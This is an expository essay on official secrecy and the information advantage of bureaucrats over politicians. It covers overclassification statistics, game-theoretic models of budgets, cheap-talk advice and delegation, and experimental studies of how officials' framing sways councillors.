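Moynihan also chaired the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which reported to Congress in 1997. The commission counted nearly 400,000 new Top Secret designations in 1995. The great majority were "derivative", meaning that an official had reused information already marked secret. The commission concluded that officials too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. It did not measure what share of the secrets was unnecessary, which would have required experts to reread a representative sample.

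Estimates of that share have come mostly from people with long experience of the system. At a congressional hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, suggested that about half of classification decisions were excessive. J. William Leonard, who directed the government's Information Security Oversight Office, thought the problem was at least that large. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that about three quarters of the classified material he had read for it should not have been secret. These are impressions, and the three may not have applied the same standard. For example, a document marked Top Secret that deserved only a lower marking is over-classified, but it may still have been right to keep it from the public.

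Decisions on appeal provide firmer evidence, because somebody has reviewed the documents. Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro reported in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011) that an interagency appeals panel had overruled the original agency, wholly or partly, in roughly two thirds of its cases. The same rate would probably not hold for all secrets, because people appeal when they expect to win and many of the documents were old enough for the danger to have passed.

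The oversight office's annual totals measure how much officials classify, not whether the secrecy is needed. The office reported about 23 million derivative classification decisions in 2008, 95 million in 2012 and 49 million in 2017. Much of the early increase came from a new rule for counting emails and other electronic records. The office later dropped the count from its annual reports, so no comparable recent total exists.

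These figures don't show why officials classify too much. Weber attributed official secrecy to officials' interest in power, and Erwin Griswold's later account gives that explanation some support. As Solicitor General, Griswold had asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication, and that officials who classified documents were mainly worried about embarrassment. But caution would also produce many unnecessary secrets, because officials may lose their jobs for releasing the wrong document but rarely suffer for classifying a harmless one. The decisions about emails were mostly routine, and it is hard to see each of them as part of a struggle with Congress.

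### The case for confidential advice

Defenders of secrecy argue that officials need privacy to give honest advice. An official who expects to see his memorandum in the newspaper may leave out the minister's worst option or soften a warning the minister needs to hear. Negotiators may refuse to compromise if their supporters can watch. Riese also describes a constitutional version. Germany's Constitutional Court recognises a core area of executive responsibility in which the government may deliberate without disclosure. If parliament took part in decisions before the government had made them, it could not judge them independently afterwards.

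There is some evidence that publicity discourages dissent. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage studied the committee that sets American interest rates, which agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings after a delay. They found that members became less willing to voice disagreement in discussion. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found signs of conformity after the change, but inexperienced members prepared more thoroughly and their contributions became more influential. Because publication had both effects, the committee's experience does not settle whether advisers work better in private.

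Critics dispute the constitutional argument as well. Riese cites the legal historian Wegener, who objects in *Der geheime Staat* (2006) that disclosing information to parliament does not take the decision away from the government. Open debate can also raise options that officials overlook out of habit. In the typhoid case, a reader in the neighbouring town could have told the ministry that the mayor who refused to sell water had retired.

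The argument from candour is strongest for opinions exchanged before a decision. It is much weaker for facts, since the note about the storm would have been just as accurate if the official had expected to see it in print. It also doesn't justify withholding anything from the master, since the candid advice is meant for him. A minister can promise his officials that he won't publish their memoranda and still insist on reading all of them.

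Weber accepted a form of the argument for foreign policy. During the war, hundreds of people learned of confidential discussions about submarine warfare through the Reichstag's Main Committee, and distorted versions reached the press. He called this a scandal and a threat to national security. He wanted a small group of trusted party leaders to discuss such questions with the government under a guarantee of confidentiality. He thought publicity was appropriate for a final, carefully considered statement of policy, but that during deliberations it could make negotiators less objective and even prevent peace. He did not extend this argument to domestic administration, where he wanted committees to report regularly to the public.

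This proposal would still keep the secret from the public, but elected politicians would know it and could challenge the officials' account. The politicians may then become secretive themselves. The Weimar Republic's constitution of 1919 gave parliament the right to investigate, as Weber had demanded, but Wegener finds that secrecy remained the rule in the administration, where much of the old staff and its traditions survived. Parliamentary inquiries tended to adopt the secretive practices of the offices they were supposed to control. This added to the already widespread contempt for parliament, and critics such as the jurist Carl Schmitt used parliament's failings to argue for a state in which the executive acted without public discussion.

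## Formal models of an expert who advises a less informed decision-maker

Economists and political scientists have used mathematical models to study two questions Weber did not answer, namely how much a master loses by knowing less than his officials and when he would do better to let them decide. Modellers specify what each person wants and knows, then work out what everyone would do if they all reasoned correctly. The solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

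### A bureau that hides its costs

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), the American economist William Niskanen asked what a government bureau would do if its head wanted the largest possible budget. He thought that most officials had reason to want a large budget, because salary, reputation and power tend to grow with it, and even an official who only wants to serve the public needs money to do so. Whether real officials behave this way is an empirical question. Niskanen developed the model in his 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, and concluded that most bureaus are too large.

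The bureau offers parliament a year's work for a single sum, which parliament can accept or reject. Parliament values an amount of work Q at aQ − bQ², where a is roughly the value of the first unit and b determines how fast the value of further units falls. The work costs cQ + dQ², where c is roughly the cost of the first unit and d determines how fast the cost of further units rises. Only the bureau knows these costs. The best quantity for the country is (a − c) / [2(b + d)], where a further unit would cost as much as it is worth.

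The bureau wants to produce more than the efficient quantity. Its budget must cover its costs but can't exceed what the work is worth to parliament, so it expands until total value, aQ − bQ², equals total cost, cQ + dQ². This happens at Q = (a − c) / (b + d), which is twice the efficient quantity.

To illustrate with one of Niskanen's numerical examples, suppose the bureau inspects waterworks. The first inspection is worth 200 and each further one is worth 1 less, while the first costs 75 and each further one costs 0.25 more. The efficient number is 100. Those inspections are worth 15,000 and cost 8,750, so the country gains 6,250. The bureau instead offers 200 inspections for 20,000, or none at all, although the last inspection costs 125 and is worth nothing. The 200 inspections are worth exactly 20,000 in total, so parliament neither gains nor loses by accepting.

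This bureau spends all its money on inspections, so an auditor would find no waste, but it carries out too many of them. Waste appears when costs are lower. If the first inspection cost only 25, the bureau would still stop at 200 inspections, because parliament wouldn't pay for any more. The work would cost 10,000, and the bureau would have another 10,000 to spend on unnecessary staff. In general, a bureau with such low costs stops at a/2b, the quantity at which its budget is largest.

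### Miller and Moe's objection

The bureau's hidden costs are official information in Weber's sense, but hiding them is not enough to produce this result. Parliament must also be unable to reply that it wants only 100 inspections. Miller and Moe (1983) pointed out in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* that legislatures make the final decision on budgets. They considered it irrational for Niskanen's legislature to disclose the most it would pay for every quantity and then let the bureau choose.

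They kept Niskanen's equations but added a legislative committee that represents the whole legislature and pays a flat price per unit. The committee can hide how much it values the work and require the bureau to state first how much it would do at each possible price. The bureau still wants the largest budget, which at any given price it gets by promising as much work as the price will cover, so its best answer reveals its true average costs. The committee then chooses the quantity it prefers, which is also the efficient one. With the figures above, it buys 100 inspections for 8,750.

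If the committee discloses its demand first, the bureau can exploit this by claiming that inspections cost 100 each. The committee then buys 100 of them for 10,000, which is 1,250 more than the bureau needs. That quantity is efficient only by coincidence, and with other costs it could be too large or too small. The bureau gains from its private knowledge, but parliament still gains 5,000, whereas in Niskanen's model it gained nothing.

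Niskanen had defended his assumption by saying that committee members often want the service they oversee more than the legislature as a whole does. Miller and Moe found that his result returns if such a committee wants the service strongly enough and discloses the legislature's demand to the bureau. But they thought the legislature deserved most of the blame in that case, because it had given its own members the power to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. They also noted that research on budgeting had described appropriations committees as frugal.

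Their own solution depends heavily on what the bureau wants. An official who prefers spare money to a large budget behaves like a private monopolist and will overstate his costs even if the committee hides its demand. With these figures, the committee would then buy only 83 inspections. According to *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, a set of study notes on adambrown.info, Niskanen later assumed a similar motive, that officials want the difference between what they receive and what the work costs. A committee will also find it hard to hide its demand for long, because each year's budget shows what it was willing to pay.

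Even so, the objection adds to Weber's account of secrecy, in which officials have secrets that their masters need to discover. A master also has private knowledge of what he wants and how much he would give up for it. An official who doesn't know this can't tell how far he can safely exaggerate.

### Advice the master cannot check

In Niskanen's model the bureau makes an offer, but most officials give advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows the relevant fact and can say anything he likes about it. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the message affects the adviser and the decision-maker only through the decision that follows.

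Suppose a minister has to decide how much to spend on repairing a waterworks. He thinks the repairs are equally likely to require any sum from nothing to a million marks. His official knows the true figure. The minister wants to spend that much, while the official always wants to spend 50,000 marks more, which is a bias of 0.05 on a scale where a million marks is 1. Each man's loss is the square of the difference between the sum spent and the sum he wanted, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

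The official can't report an exact figure that the minister will believe. If the minister believed every figure, the official would add 50,000 to the true one. The minister would know this and subtract 50,000, so the official would add 100,000, and so on.

The official can still be credible if he reports only that the need is low, medium or high, provided that each boundary between categories falls where he is indifferent between the two reports. Otherwise he would misreport needs near the boundary. In the example, "low" means a need below 0.133, "medium" means between 0.133 and 0.467, and "high" means anything above that. The minister spends the amount that matches the middle of the reported range, which is about 67,000, 300,000 or 733,000 marks.

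At the first boundary, a true need of 0.133, the official would like to spend 0.183, which is 0.117 away from both the response to "low" (0.067) and the response to "medium" (0.3). The same calculation works at the second boundary, 0.467. Each category has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.2. Three categories with widths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 exactly fill the scale. A fourth would not fit, because the second, third and fourth categories would have to be at least 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 wide, which adds up to more than 1. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the general condition, although he gives the bias to the person receiving the advice, which reverses the order of the categories. If b now stands for the bias, N messages are possible only when 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

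The minister's errors can be much larger than the official's bias. If the repairs cost 500,000 marks, the official reports a high need and the minister spends 733,000, although the official wanted only 550,000. Both would prefer a more exact report. But if the minister believed a report of exactly 500,000, an official whose repairs cost only 450,000 would make the same report.

Advice is most precise when it goes against the adviser's interest. An official who wants to spend more has little reason to say that a need is low, so a minister learns a good deal when the official says so. A report of "high" is less precise because it covers more than half the scale. Ministers who know which way their officials lean can use this rule without doing any mathematics.

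Without advice, the minister would always spend half a million, and his expected loss would be 0.0833. The three-message report cuts that loss by about four fifths, to 0.0159. If the official had no bias, he could report the exact figure, and the minister would lose nothing despite knowing nothing about waterworks. Weber's account needs an important correction here, because a gap in knowledge harms the master only when he and his adviser want different things. Even a small difference in what they want can keep much of the adviser's information from reaching the master.

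The model does not guarantee that the minister will get even this much. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024) notes that every game of this kind also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the minister ignores the official's reports because they mean nothing, and the official has no reason to make them informative because the minister ignores them. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect to do best with the largest possible number of messages, judging before the official learns the true figure. This gives them a reason to settle on that equilibrium, but they may not reach it. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria with such categories exist, and supplied a correct one.

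### Why a rational master may hand over the decision

The minister could instead let the official decide. The official would spend 50,000 marks too much every time, and the minister's loss would be 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. This is less than a sixth of his loss when he listens to advice and decides for himself.

Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that this result holds more generally. A master does better to delegate than to ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is large compared with his own uncertainty. An official who makes the decision uses everything he knows, but if he only advises, his attempts to influence the master make the advice vague, and this vagueness harms the master more than the official's bias would have. The following table gives the master's expected losses for several biases in the waterworks example, assuming that the two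 sides use as many messages as they can.

| Official's bias | Credible messages | Loss if the master decides after advice | Loss if the official decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

In this example, delegating the decision is better for the master than taking advice whenever the advice could tell him anything. Delegation becomes the worse choice only at a bias of about 0.29, when the official's advice is already worthless and the master should make his own guess. The master's uncertainty matters as much as the bias. If the minister already knew the cost of the repairs to within a range of 100,000 marks, he could choose the middle of the range and lose only about 0.0008 on average. That is less than he would lose by delegating to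 an official with a bias of 0.05, so he should keep the decision.

The minister cannot get the same benefit by keeping the final decision and promising always to follow the advice, because the promise would not be credible. Once the official names an exact sum, the minister will want to subtract 50,000 marks, and the official will expect it. Delegation works only because the minister gives up the power to correct the official. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually makes the master worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An official who fears a veto has reason to propose what will pass, even if he thinks something else is needed.

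This depends on the minister being able to adjust the advice by small amounts. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) contrasts this with a choice among separate alternatives. If the master has only a few alternatives, and he and his adviser do not disagree too much, overruling the adviser may not be worth it, so the master can keep the formal right to decide and still follow the advice. Ministers often face the second kind of choice. In the typhoid case, the minister could close the waterworks or press for a filter, but he couldn't order part of a filter to allow for his official's enthusiasm.

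A credulous minister would do surprisingly well in the waterworks example. If he spent whatever sum the official named, the official would name the true need plus 50,000, and the minister's loss would again be 0.0025, because he would be delegating the decision without knowing it. With a bias of 0.3, the same trust would leave him worse off than ignoring the advice, and he can't tell which situation he is in. Crawford and Sobel avoid this problem by assuming that the master knows the size of the bias and reasons perfectly. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) relaxes the assumption of perfect reasoning with a financial adviser whose client may or may not recognize that the advice is strategic.

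The master also needs to know how to correct for a bias. A minister who knows that his official adds 50,000 marks can subtract 50,000, but one who distrusts a recommended filter still doesn't know which other filter would be better. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) models decisions with many possible actions and much uncertainty. In one equilibrium, the expert gets exactly the outcome she would have chosen with full authority. Of all these results, this comes closest to Weber's "overtowering" official, because the master keeps every formal power but the outcome is the same as if he had none. However, two people could settle on a different equilibrium.

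### An official who has to find things out

The models so far assume that the official already knows the answer. In Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), he learns it only if he makes an effort. They said that their approach followed Weber, and they distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A master with formal authority can always overrule his subordinate, but he won't when the subordinate is much better informed and their aims do not conflict too much.

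Suppose a minister and an official are looking for a way to improve a town's water supply. Several projects look identical until somebody investigates, and at least one would be disastrous, so an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick one at random. Each investigates separately and learns either everything about the projects or nothing. If the minister is informed, he chooses the project he likes best. If only the official is informed, he recommends his own favourite, and the minister approves it because he still prefers it to doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

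The minister's favourite project is worth 1 to him, and the official's favourite is worth 0.8 to him. The minister is informed with probability E, and the official with probability e. The minister's expected payoff, before subtracting his costs of learning, is E + (1 − E) × e × 0.8.

The official's effort depends on how likely he is to get his way. Investigating is tiresome, and it benefits him only when the minister is uninformed. If additional effort becomes steadily more tiresome, then with suitable numbers e equals 1 − E. The official will then always investigate successfully if the minister never knows anything, and won't investigate at all if the minister always knows everything.

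If E is 0, the official does all the work and makes all the decisions, and the minister gets 0.8. If E is 1, the minister makes every decision himself and gets 1. If E is 0.375, the minister gets only 0.6875. He is informed in three eighths of cases, which discourages the official but isn't often enough for the minister to replace him. In nearly a quarter of cases, neither man knows anything and the town gets nothing. The minister has to be informed three quarters of the time to get the 0.8 he got when he knew nothing.

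This result depends on several conditions. In this version, partial knowledge can leave the minister worse off than ignorance only if the official's favourite project is worth more than half as much to the minister as the minister's own favourite. If their aims conflict more than that, any extra knowledge helps the minister. The result also assumes that the official works only to get his own way, whereas Weber's official also cares about his code of honour and his promotion. If the official investigates just as thoroughly whether or not the minister may overrule him, the minister always gains from knowing more.

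Some of the same danger exists even when the adviser's knowledge is free. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) gave Crawford and Sobel's decision-maker some imperfect information of her own and found that this can make the expert's report less informative. A master considering hiring his own adviser should therefore weigh what he would learn from that adviser against what his officials might stop telling him.

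Aghion and Tirole point out that being busy can solve part of the minister's problem. He would like his official to believe that he won't interfere, but he will be tempted to if he has time to investigate. If he has too many subordinates to investigate most cases, his subordinates have more reason to work. Urgent decisions and divided supervision have a similar effect, since both make it harder for superiors to intervene. Having only ten minutes made the minister in the typhoid example dependent on his section, but may also have encouraged the section to prepare the case properly.

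The model also allows two explanations for a minister who signs everything his officials put in front of him. He may have lost control to them, which is the domination Weber would have seen, or he may know how much he doesn't know and be making the best decision available to him. An observer can't tell which without knowing how far the officials' aims differ from the minister's.

An uninformed minister can still use his formal authority. If the official might like a project that would harm the minister, the minister can refuse to approve anything until he sees evidence that rules this out. This works only if he can verify the evidence. Aghion and Tirole call information he can verify "hard" and information he has to take on trust "soft". A minister who can't verify anything can still say no, but he will reject good projects along with bad ones.

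Hidir and Migrow describe a principal who gives up the formal right to decide but keeps control. If she is efficient enough at gathering information, she can delegate the decision to an agent and then recommend what he should do. Her recommendation persuades him, and he works harder than he would have under her orders. Real authority belongs to whoever gives advice that the other person has reason to follow, and this is sometimes the superior.

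### When an official keeps information to himself

Aghion and Tirole also give a condition under which an official will withhold information, which Weber attributed to an instinct for power. Suppose the official knows something that would help the minister investigate, and that the minister's favourite project is worth half as much to the official as the one the official would recommend. If the official shares what he knows, the minister is more likely to become informed and choose his own favourite. If the minister stays uninformed, the official gets the full value of his recommended project, but only if his own investigation succeeds. The official should therefore share what he knows only if his chance of success is below one half.

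So a competent official has more reason to be secretive than an incompetent one, who needs the minister's help. Conflicting aims also encourage secrecy, because they make the minister's choice worth less to the official. But if the official holds the formal right to decide, he always gains when the minister is better informed, because the minister can then only make suggestions. When their aims conflict strongly, the minister may therefore learn more by giving up the right to overrule. This would be of little help to a parliament, which can't give away its powers each time a ministry withholds information.

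An official sometimes has nothing to hide because he chose not to find out. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the expert must spend resources to learn anything. The expert then reports everything he knows, because he has no reason to spend resources on details he would never report. A parliament that inspected this official's files would find little information, and none that he had withheld.

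### Secret files and like-minded officials

These models leave out Weber's official secret, which an administration can invoke even against people who have no decision to make. The advisers merely have private knowledge. The models include no newspaper asking for the file and no law that punishes a clerk for handing it over. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, mentions another type of model, in which the law or the evidence limits what an adviser can say. If an official may stay silent but can't lie, a minister who knows that the official has the figures can treat his silence as a bad sign.

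The minister can draw that conclusion only if he knows there is something to disclose. In Crawford and Sobel's model, he knows every possible state of the waterworks and how likely each one is, but not which one is true. Truman was not in that position if he never heard of Venona, and neither was the minister who didn't know that a pipe from the neighbouring town was possible. The calculated losses therefore leave out what the master loses by never considering an option.

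The models also treat the administration as one person with one bias. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* objects that politicians delegate to institutions, whose members want different things. In the usual models, a politician should choose the agent whose views are closest to his own. This advice can fail when the agent is a hierarchy, because the person at the top does not fully control what the others do.

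Sato models a politician who can consult more than one bureaucrat and can discipline a bureaucrat after seeing how a project turned out. A second opinion can help if one official is slanting his advice, but Weber was at least as worried about officials who agree with one another. Two Prussian officials with the same conservative background might give the same slanted advice without ever having discussed it, and the minister would then mistake their agreement for confirmation.

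Their shared outlook could also mislead the officials themselves. Officials who have spent their careers together may all sincerely but wrongly believe that a town can't run its own waterworks. If a minister follows Dessein's advice and lets them decide, the decision will reflect that mistake as well as their expertise. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser knows the truth and wants a different decision, so the only problem is what he chooses to report. *Optimally Biased Expertise* allows for an adviser whose beliefs differ from his principal's, but a model with one adviser can't explain how a whole service comes to share the same beliefs. The review *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy* argues that this literature's preoccupation with technical questions has been limiting and in some respects misleading.

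## What studies of real officials and politicians have found

Formal models show how an official could exploit private knowledge, but not whether real officials do. Researchers can seldom watch it happen. An official who slanted a memorandum has good reason to deny it, and a politician who relied on it may not want to look incompetent. Influence can also run in either direction. If a ministry recommends a sand filter and the minister orders one, the ministry may have persuaded him, or it may have recommended the filter because it knew he wanted one.

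To get around these difficulties, *How bureaucrats shape political decisions* (Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew, 2021) used experiments with officials and politicians from five political systems. It introduced the problem with a famous case in which a president seems to have relied on bad advice.

### Kennedy and the air strike

In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy had to decide how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to Blom-Hansen and colleagues, who draw on a 1971 study by the political scientist Graham Allison, Kennedy preferred a limited, "surgical" air strike, but the Air Force told him that this was impossible and that any attack would have to be massive. He chose a blockade instead, which eventually succeeded. Civilian experts later discovered that the Air Force had been wrong and that a surgical strike would have been realistic. After the Bay of Pigs, the failed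 invasion of Cuba in 1961, Kennedy thought he had learned never to rely on experts, but Allison remarked that he had not learned this as well as he thought.

Kennedy was in much the same position as Weber's dilettante, because he could order an attack but could not check what the Air Force told him about it.

The case is weaker evidence that officials get what they want. The Air Force gave the president wrong information but may have believed it. Planners who expect blame for every missile they miss can honestly conclude that they need a much larger attack. And if the Air Force wanted a massive attack, its advice failed, because it led Kennedy to choose the blockade. The Air Force could rule out an option but could not decide which of the others the president would take. The civilian experts' verdict is also an estimate, since nobody carried out the surgical strike, and they did not have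 to reach it in the middle of a crisis.

### Are officials willing, and do politicians rely on them?

Blom-Hansen and colleagues argue that officials can shape decisions through information only if they are willing to use it for that purpose, politicians rely on it, and the way officials present it affects what politicians prefer. If any of these conditions fails, officials' superior knowledge will have only a limited effect on policy.

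The researchers tested officials' willingness with a list experiment, a method for asking about behaviour that people might not admit to. They gave one group of officials a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus one controversial statement. Each official reported only how many statements he agreed with, so nobody could tell whether he had agreed with the controversial one. Suppose officials with the short list agreed with 2.0 statements on average and those with the long list agreed with 2.6 (these figures are invented). Because the lists were assigned at random, the researchers could conclude that about 60 per cent of officials agreed with the added statement.

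The experiment showed that officials were generally willing to use information to influence political decisions. Such influence ranges from putting the best argument for a sound policy at the top of the page to leaving out what the policy would cost. An experiment of this kind measures what officials are willing to do, not how often they do it.

Blom-Hansen and colleagues used a decision board to test whether politicians rely on officials. The board is a web page on which politicians choose pieces of information from different sources. It records what they choose to read, so the researchers didn't have to ask them how much they depend on their officials. The politicians did rely on the officials' information. The researchers acknowledge that the exercise is somewhat artificial. Politicians who select an official's report may still disbelieve it, and outside an experiment they can't select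 a report that their officials never mention.

### Two ways to describe the same proposal

The last condition, that presentation matters, is the most troubling for Weber's political master, because an official can take advantage of it without lying or hiding anything. Julian Christensen (2018), in *Let's look at the facts*, reports experiments on this question from an earlier working paper that he wrote with the same three researchers. Nearly 6,000 local councillors took part: 1,025 in Denmark, 1,756 in Italy, 2,257 in Flanders (the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium) and 884 in the United States.

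In one experiment, researchers asked European councillors about a proposal to cut staffed hours at their public libraries, and American councillors about a proposal to cut walk-in hours at the local police station. Some councillors read that a neighbouring municipality had made a similar change and that 60 per cent of its citizens were satisfied. Others read that 40 per cent were dissatisfied, and a third group read only the proposal. In every country, support was highest among councillors who had read about satisfied citizens and lowest among those who had read about dissatisfied ones.

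Psychologists call this equivalence framing because the two descriptions are meant to be logically the same. That holds only if every citizen was either satisfied or dissatisfied. If some had no opinion, "60 per cent satisfied" means that fewer than 40 per cent were dissatisfied, which is better news than "40 per cent dissatisfied". Some of the councillors who responded more favourably to "60 per cent satisfied" may have noticed this difference.

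Another experiment changed which considerations the councillors had in mind when they judged a proposal to improve care for the elderly or, in the United States, public parks. One group saw the proposal under an appealing title. Another group read a reminder that the money would have to come from other policy areas and that people who did not benefit might protest. The proposal's content and cost were the same for everyone, but average support differed between the two groups by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from 1 (complete opposition) to 5 (complete support).

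A shift of this size would not turn a committed opponent into a supporter, but it could decide the vote of a councillor with no strong opinion. It is also hard to say which version an honest official should use. The reminder about other policy areas is true, and a councillor ought to consider it. But an official who adds it only to proposals he dislikes is steering the council, even though everything he writes is accurate.

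The researchers also told some councillors that a left-wing or right-wing think tank favoured policies like the one under discussion, which was to outsource technical services to private companies. They expected councillors to follow the think tank that shared their politics, but the results were inconsistent. American councillors on the right, for example, became more favourable to outsourcing whichever think tank the researchers named. An official who wants to win over a council can therefore expect more from the wording of a proposal than from naming a political ally who supports it.

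*The Political Power of Bureaucrats*, an early conference abstract on this research by Blom-Hansen, Bækgaard and Serritzlew, argued that the classic writers, though pessimistic, had underestimated officials, who can influence what politicians want as well as which proposals they consider. Weber, like Crawford and Sobel, assumed that the politician already has his own goals. If an official can make a councillor care more about the elderly by changing a title, those goals are less fixed than these writers supposed.

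### From a questionnaire to a council vote

None of this shows that officials control real decisions this way. Christensen points out that the councillors read fictional and simplified information, and that his tests do not show whether officials use framing to manipulate politicians. The participants were also local politicians in rich democracies, and members of a national parliament might respond differently. About 40 per cent of Danish councillors took part, a high rate for politicians, but those who answer surveys may not be typical.

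Each councillor also saw only one version of the proposal. In a real council, supporters of the plan will mention the satisfied citizens and opponents the dissatisfied ones. The debate may last for months, and councillors may have promised their party or their voters to vote a certain way. All this probably weakens the effect of an official's wording.

Other differences could make the effect stronger. The researchers gave everyone in a group the same text, whereas an official who has worked with a committee for years knows what each member cares about. He can also frame a series of proposals in the same direction. A survey experiment measures only the immediate effect of one sentence on one answer, so it can't show whether the combined effect in a real town hall is larger or smaller.

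### Politicians who resist the facts

Officials can supply information, but politicians may not accept it. Christensen describes several experiments in which Danish councillors interpreted facts to suit their existing views. In one, they compared a school that had better test results with one that had happier pupils, and said which was performing better overall. When the schools were called only A and B, councillors who favoured public services tended to put the pupils' wellbeing first, and those who favoured private ones tended to put test results first.

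Other councillors learned that one school was public and the other private. When the public school had the better test results, most supporters of public services decided that test results mattered more, while supporters of private services shifted toward wellbeing. Both groups apparently chose their educational goals to favour the school they wanted to win.

This could happen even when a question had only one right answer. One provider of care for the elderly had 83 satisfied and 17 dissatisfied users, and another had 127 satisfied and 43 dissatisfied. The second had more satisfied users but a lower satisfaction rate, about 75 per cent against 83. Most councillors worked this out when the providers had neutral names. When they knew which provider was municipal and which was private, they were much more likely to find the right answer if it agreed with their politics. The pattern was the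 same in four experiments, although not every comparison was statistically significant.

In *The role of evidence in politics*, Martin Baekgaard and his co-authors asked 954 Danish politicians to compare two rehabilitation centres on one, three or five kinds of treatment. The better centre was ahead on all of them. The politicians' political attitudes affected their answers more when they had five comparisons to consider than when they had one, although the researchers had expected more evidence to help. Christensen suggests that the larger table may have overwhelmed the politicians, since each comparison required another calculation.

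In another experiment, having to justify their answer in writing also made councillors more biased. This increase came from the experienced councillors. The same requirement made ordinary citizens slightly less biased, though that effect was only marginally significant. Christensen thinks politicians may learn to treat a request for reasons as a challenge to defend their position, because people judge them on whether they appear consistent.

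These results show that officials can achieve only so much with facts. A ministry with excellent evidence for private care homes may not persuade a minister who has campaigned against them. But an official who knows the minister's opinions can exploit them. If he wants a particular contract approved, he can present it as the one that best protects public services, and the minister may not examine the figures closely.

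### What officials do in ministries

Researchers have also studied officials at work, through interviews, surveys and case studies. Tobias Bach (2021), in *Bureaucracies and Policy Ideas*, reviews this research, which often starts from a 1981 book by Joel Aberbach, Robert Putnam and Bert Rockman. They compared officials and politicians in several countries and described four possible relationships between them:

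- Politicians make policy and officials merely carry it out.
- Officials contribute facts and technical expertise, while politicians contribute values and take sides between interests.
- Both take part in policymaking, but officials speak for the organised groups their department deals with, and politicians speak for the wider, unorganised public.
- Officials and politicians do essentially the same job.

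Bach considers the first and last of these unrealistic for officials in ministries. The first may describe officials who carry out laws, but not those who write them. The last is unlikely because officials and politicians enter their careers by different routes and succeed for different reasons. The book's categories describe what each side contributes, but not who prevails when they disagree. Guy Peters addressed that question in 1988 with several further models. In one, officials and politicians compete for influence, but politicians remain the main force behind policy. In another, which resembles Weber's fear, officials dominate through their expertise, knowledge of procedure and long careers, while politicians look on.

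Edward Page and Bill Jenkins studied middle-ranking British officials and found that they often played a substantial part in starting policies and in turning a minister's vague instructions into detailed ones. They say that politicians who knew how they wanted a problem solved would not need such officials. This goes further than Weber, because a minister who asks for "something to be done about water" has not chosen between cheaper water, cleaner water and fewer complaints, and the official who drafts the policy must choose for him.

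However, these officials did not simply follow their own preferences. One of their main difficulties was working out what the minister would accept. They looked for clues in the government's general policy, their earlier dealings with ministers, their consultations with interested groups and their department's established priorities. Because a minister would have to approve the proposal, his likely reaction influenced it long before he saw it. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy".

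Such anticipation is real political control, and counting how often ministers change their officials' drafts will miss it. But officials have to anticipate only the objections a minister is able to make. In the typhoid case, they would have known that the minister disliked spending money and would have dropped an expensive filter before he could reject it, but they had no reason to worry about his reaction to the missing pipe.

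A case study by Mireille Paquet shows how political support and official discretion can work together. A team of officials received a broad political mandate to develop an immigration policy, but the mandate left the central problem almost undefined. The officials defined it themselves, and so largely decided what the policy was about. They then worked out a proposal in consultation with researchers and other parts of the government. When their superiors later pressed them to rewrite it to match the government's overall agenda, the original mandate helped them resist, and they made changes but kept the core.

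Bach warns that researchers tend to select cases like this one, in which the officials' ideas succeeded. Such cases show how officials can influence policy but not how often they do. Page's later comparison of five countries and the European Commission found that direct political control over officials who write rules varied substantially between systems.

Ministers are short of time, so they concentrate on some policies and delegate the rest. Senior civil servants told Paul 't Hart and Anchrit Wille that an effective minister picks a few flagship projects. That may be good advice, but civil servants who would like to run everything else themselves have an interest in giving it. Even on the projects they care about most, ministers depend on the ministry for ideas.

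It is plausible that ministers who serve longer or have more staff of their own keep more control, but the fact that busy ministers delegate does not establish this. A minister with ten extra assistants might use them to check his officials' work on existing projects, or he might start ten new projects and depend on officials for all of them. To find out, researchers would have to compare ministers who ran similar departments with different amounts of time or staff.

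### Do officials want larger budgets?

Niskanen's model, in which a bureau gets an excessive budget because its costs are hidden, depends on what officials want. Bach finds limited evidence that officials' policy ideas come from fixed personal preferences that they pursue for their own benefit. He thinks it more likely that officials acquire their preferences from their organisation. They specialise, come to see problems as their own section does, and defend its territory against other sections. An official who has spent twenty years inspecting bad waterworks may sincerely believe that the country needs more inspections.

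This counts against Niskanen's account of motives, but it does not prove that bureaus are the right size. The sincere inspector and a colleague who wants a grander office may ask for the same budget, so a researcher who found that bureaus usually request more money could not tell which kind of official was asking. If parliament granted the request, that would not show that the bureau had exploited its private knowledge, because parliament might have wanted more inspections too. A direct test would require the bureau's true costs and the most parliament was willing to pay, and both sides have reasons to conceal these.

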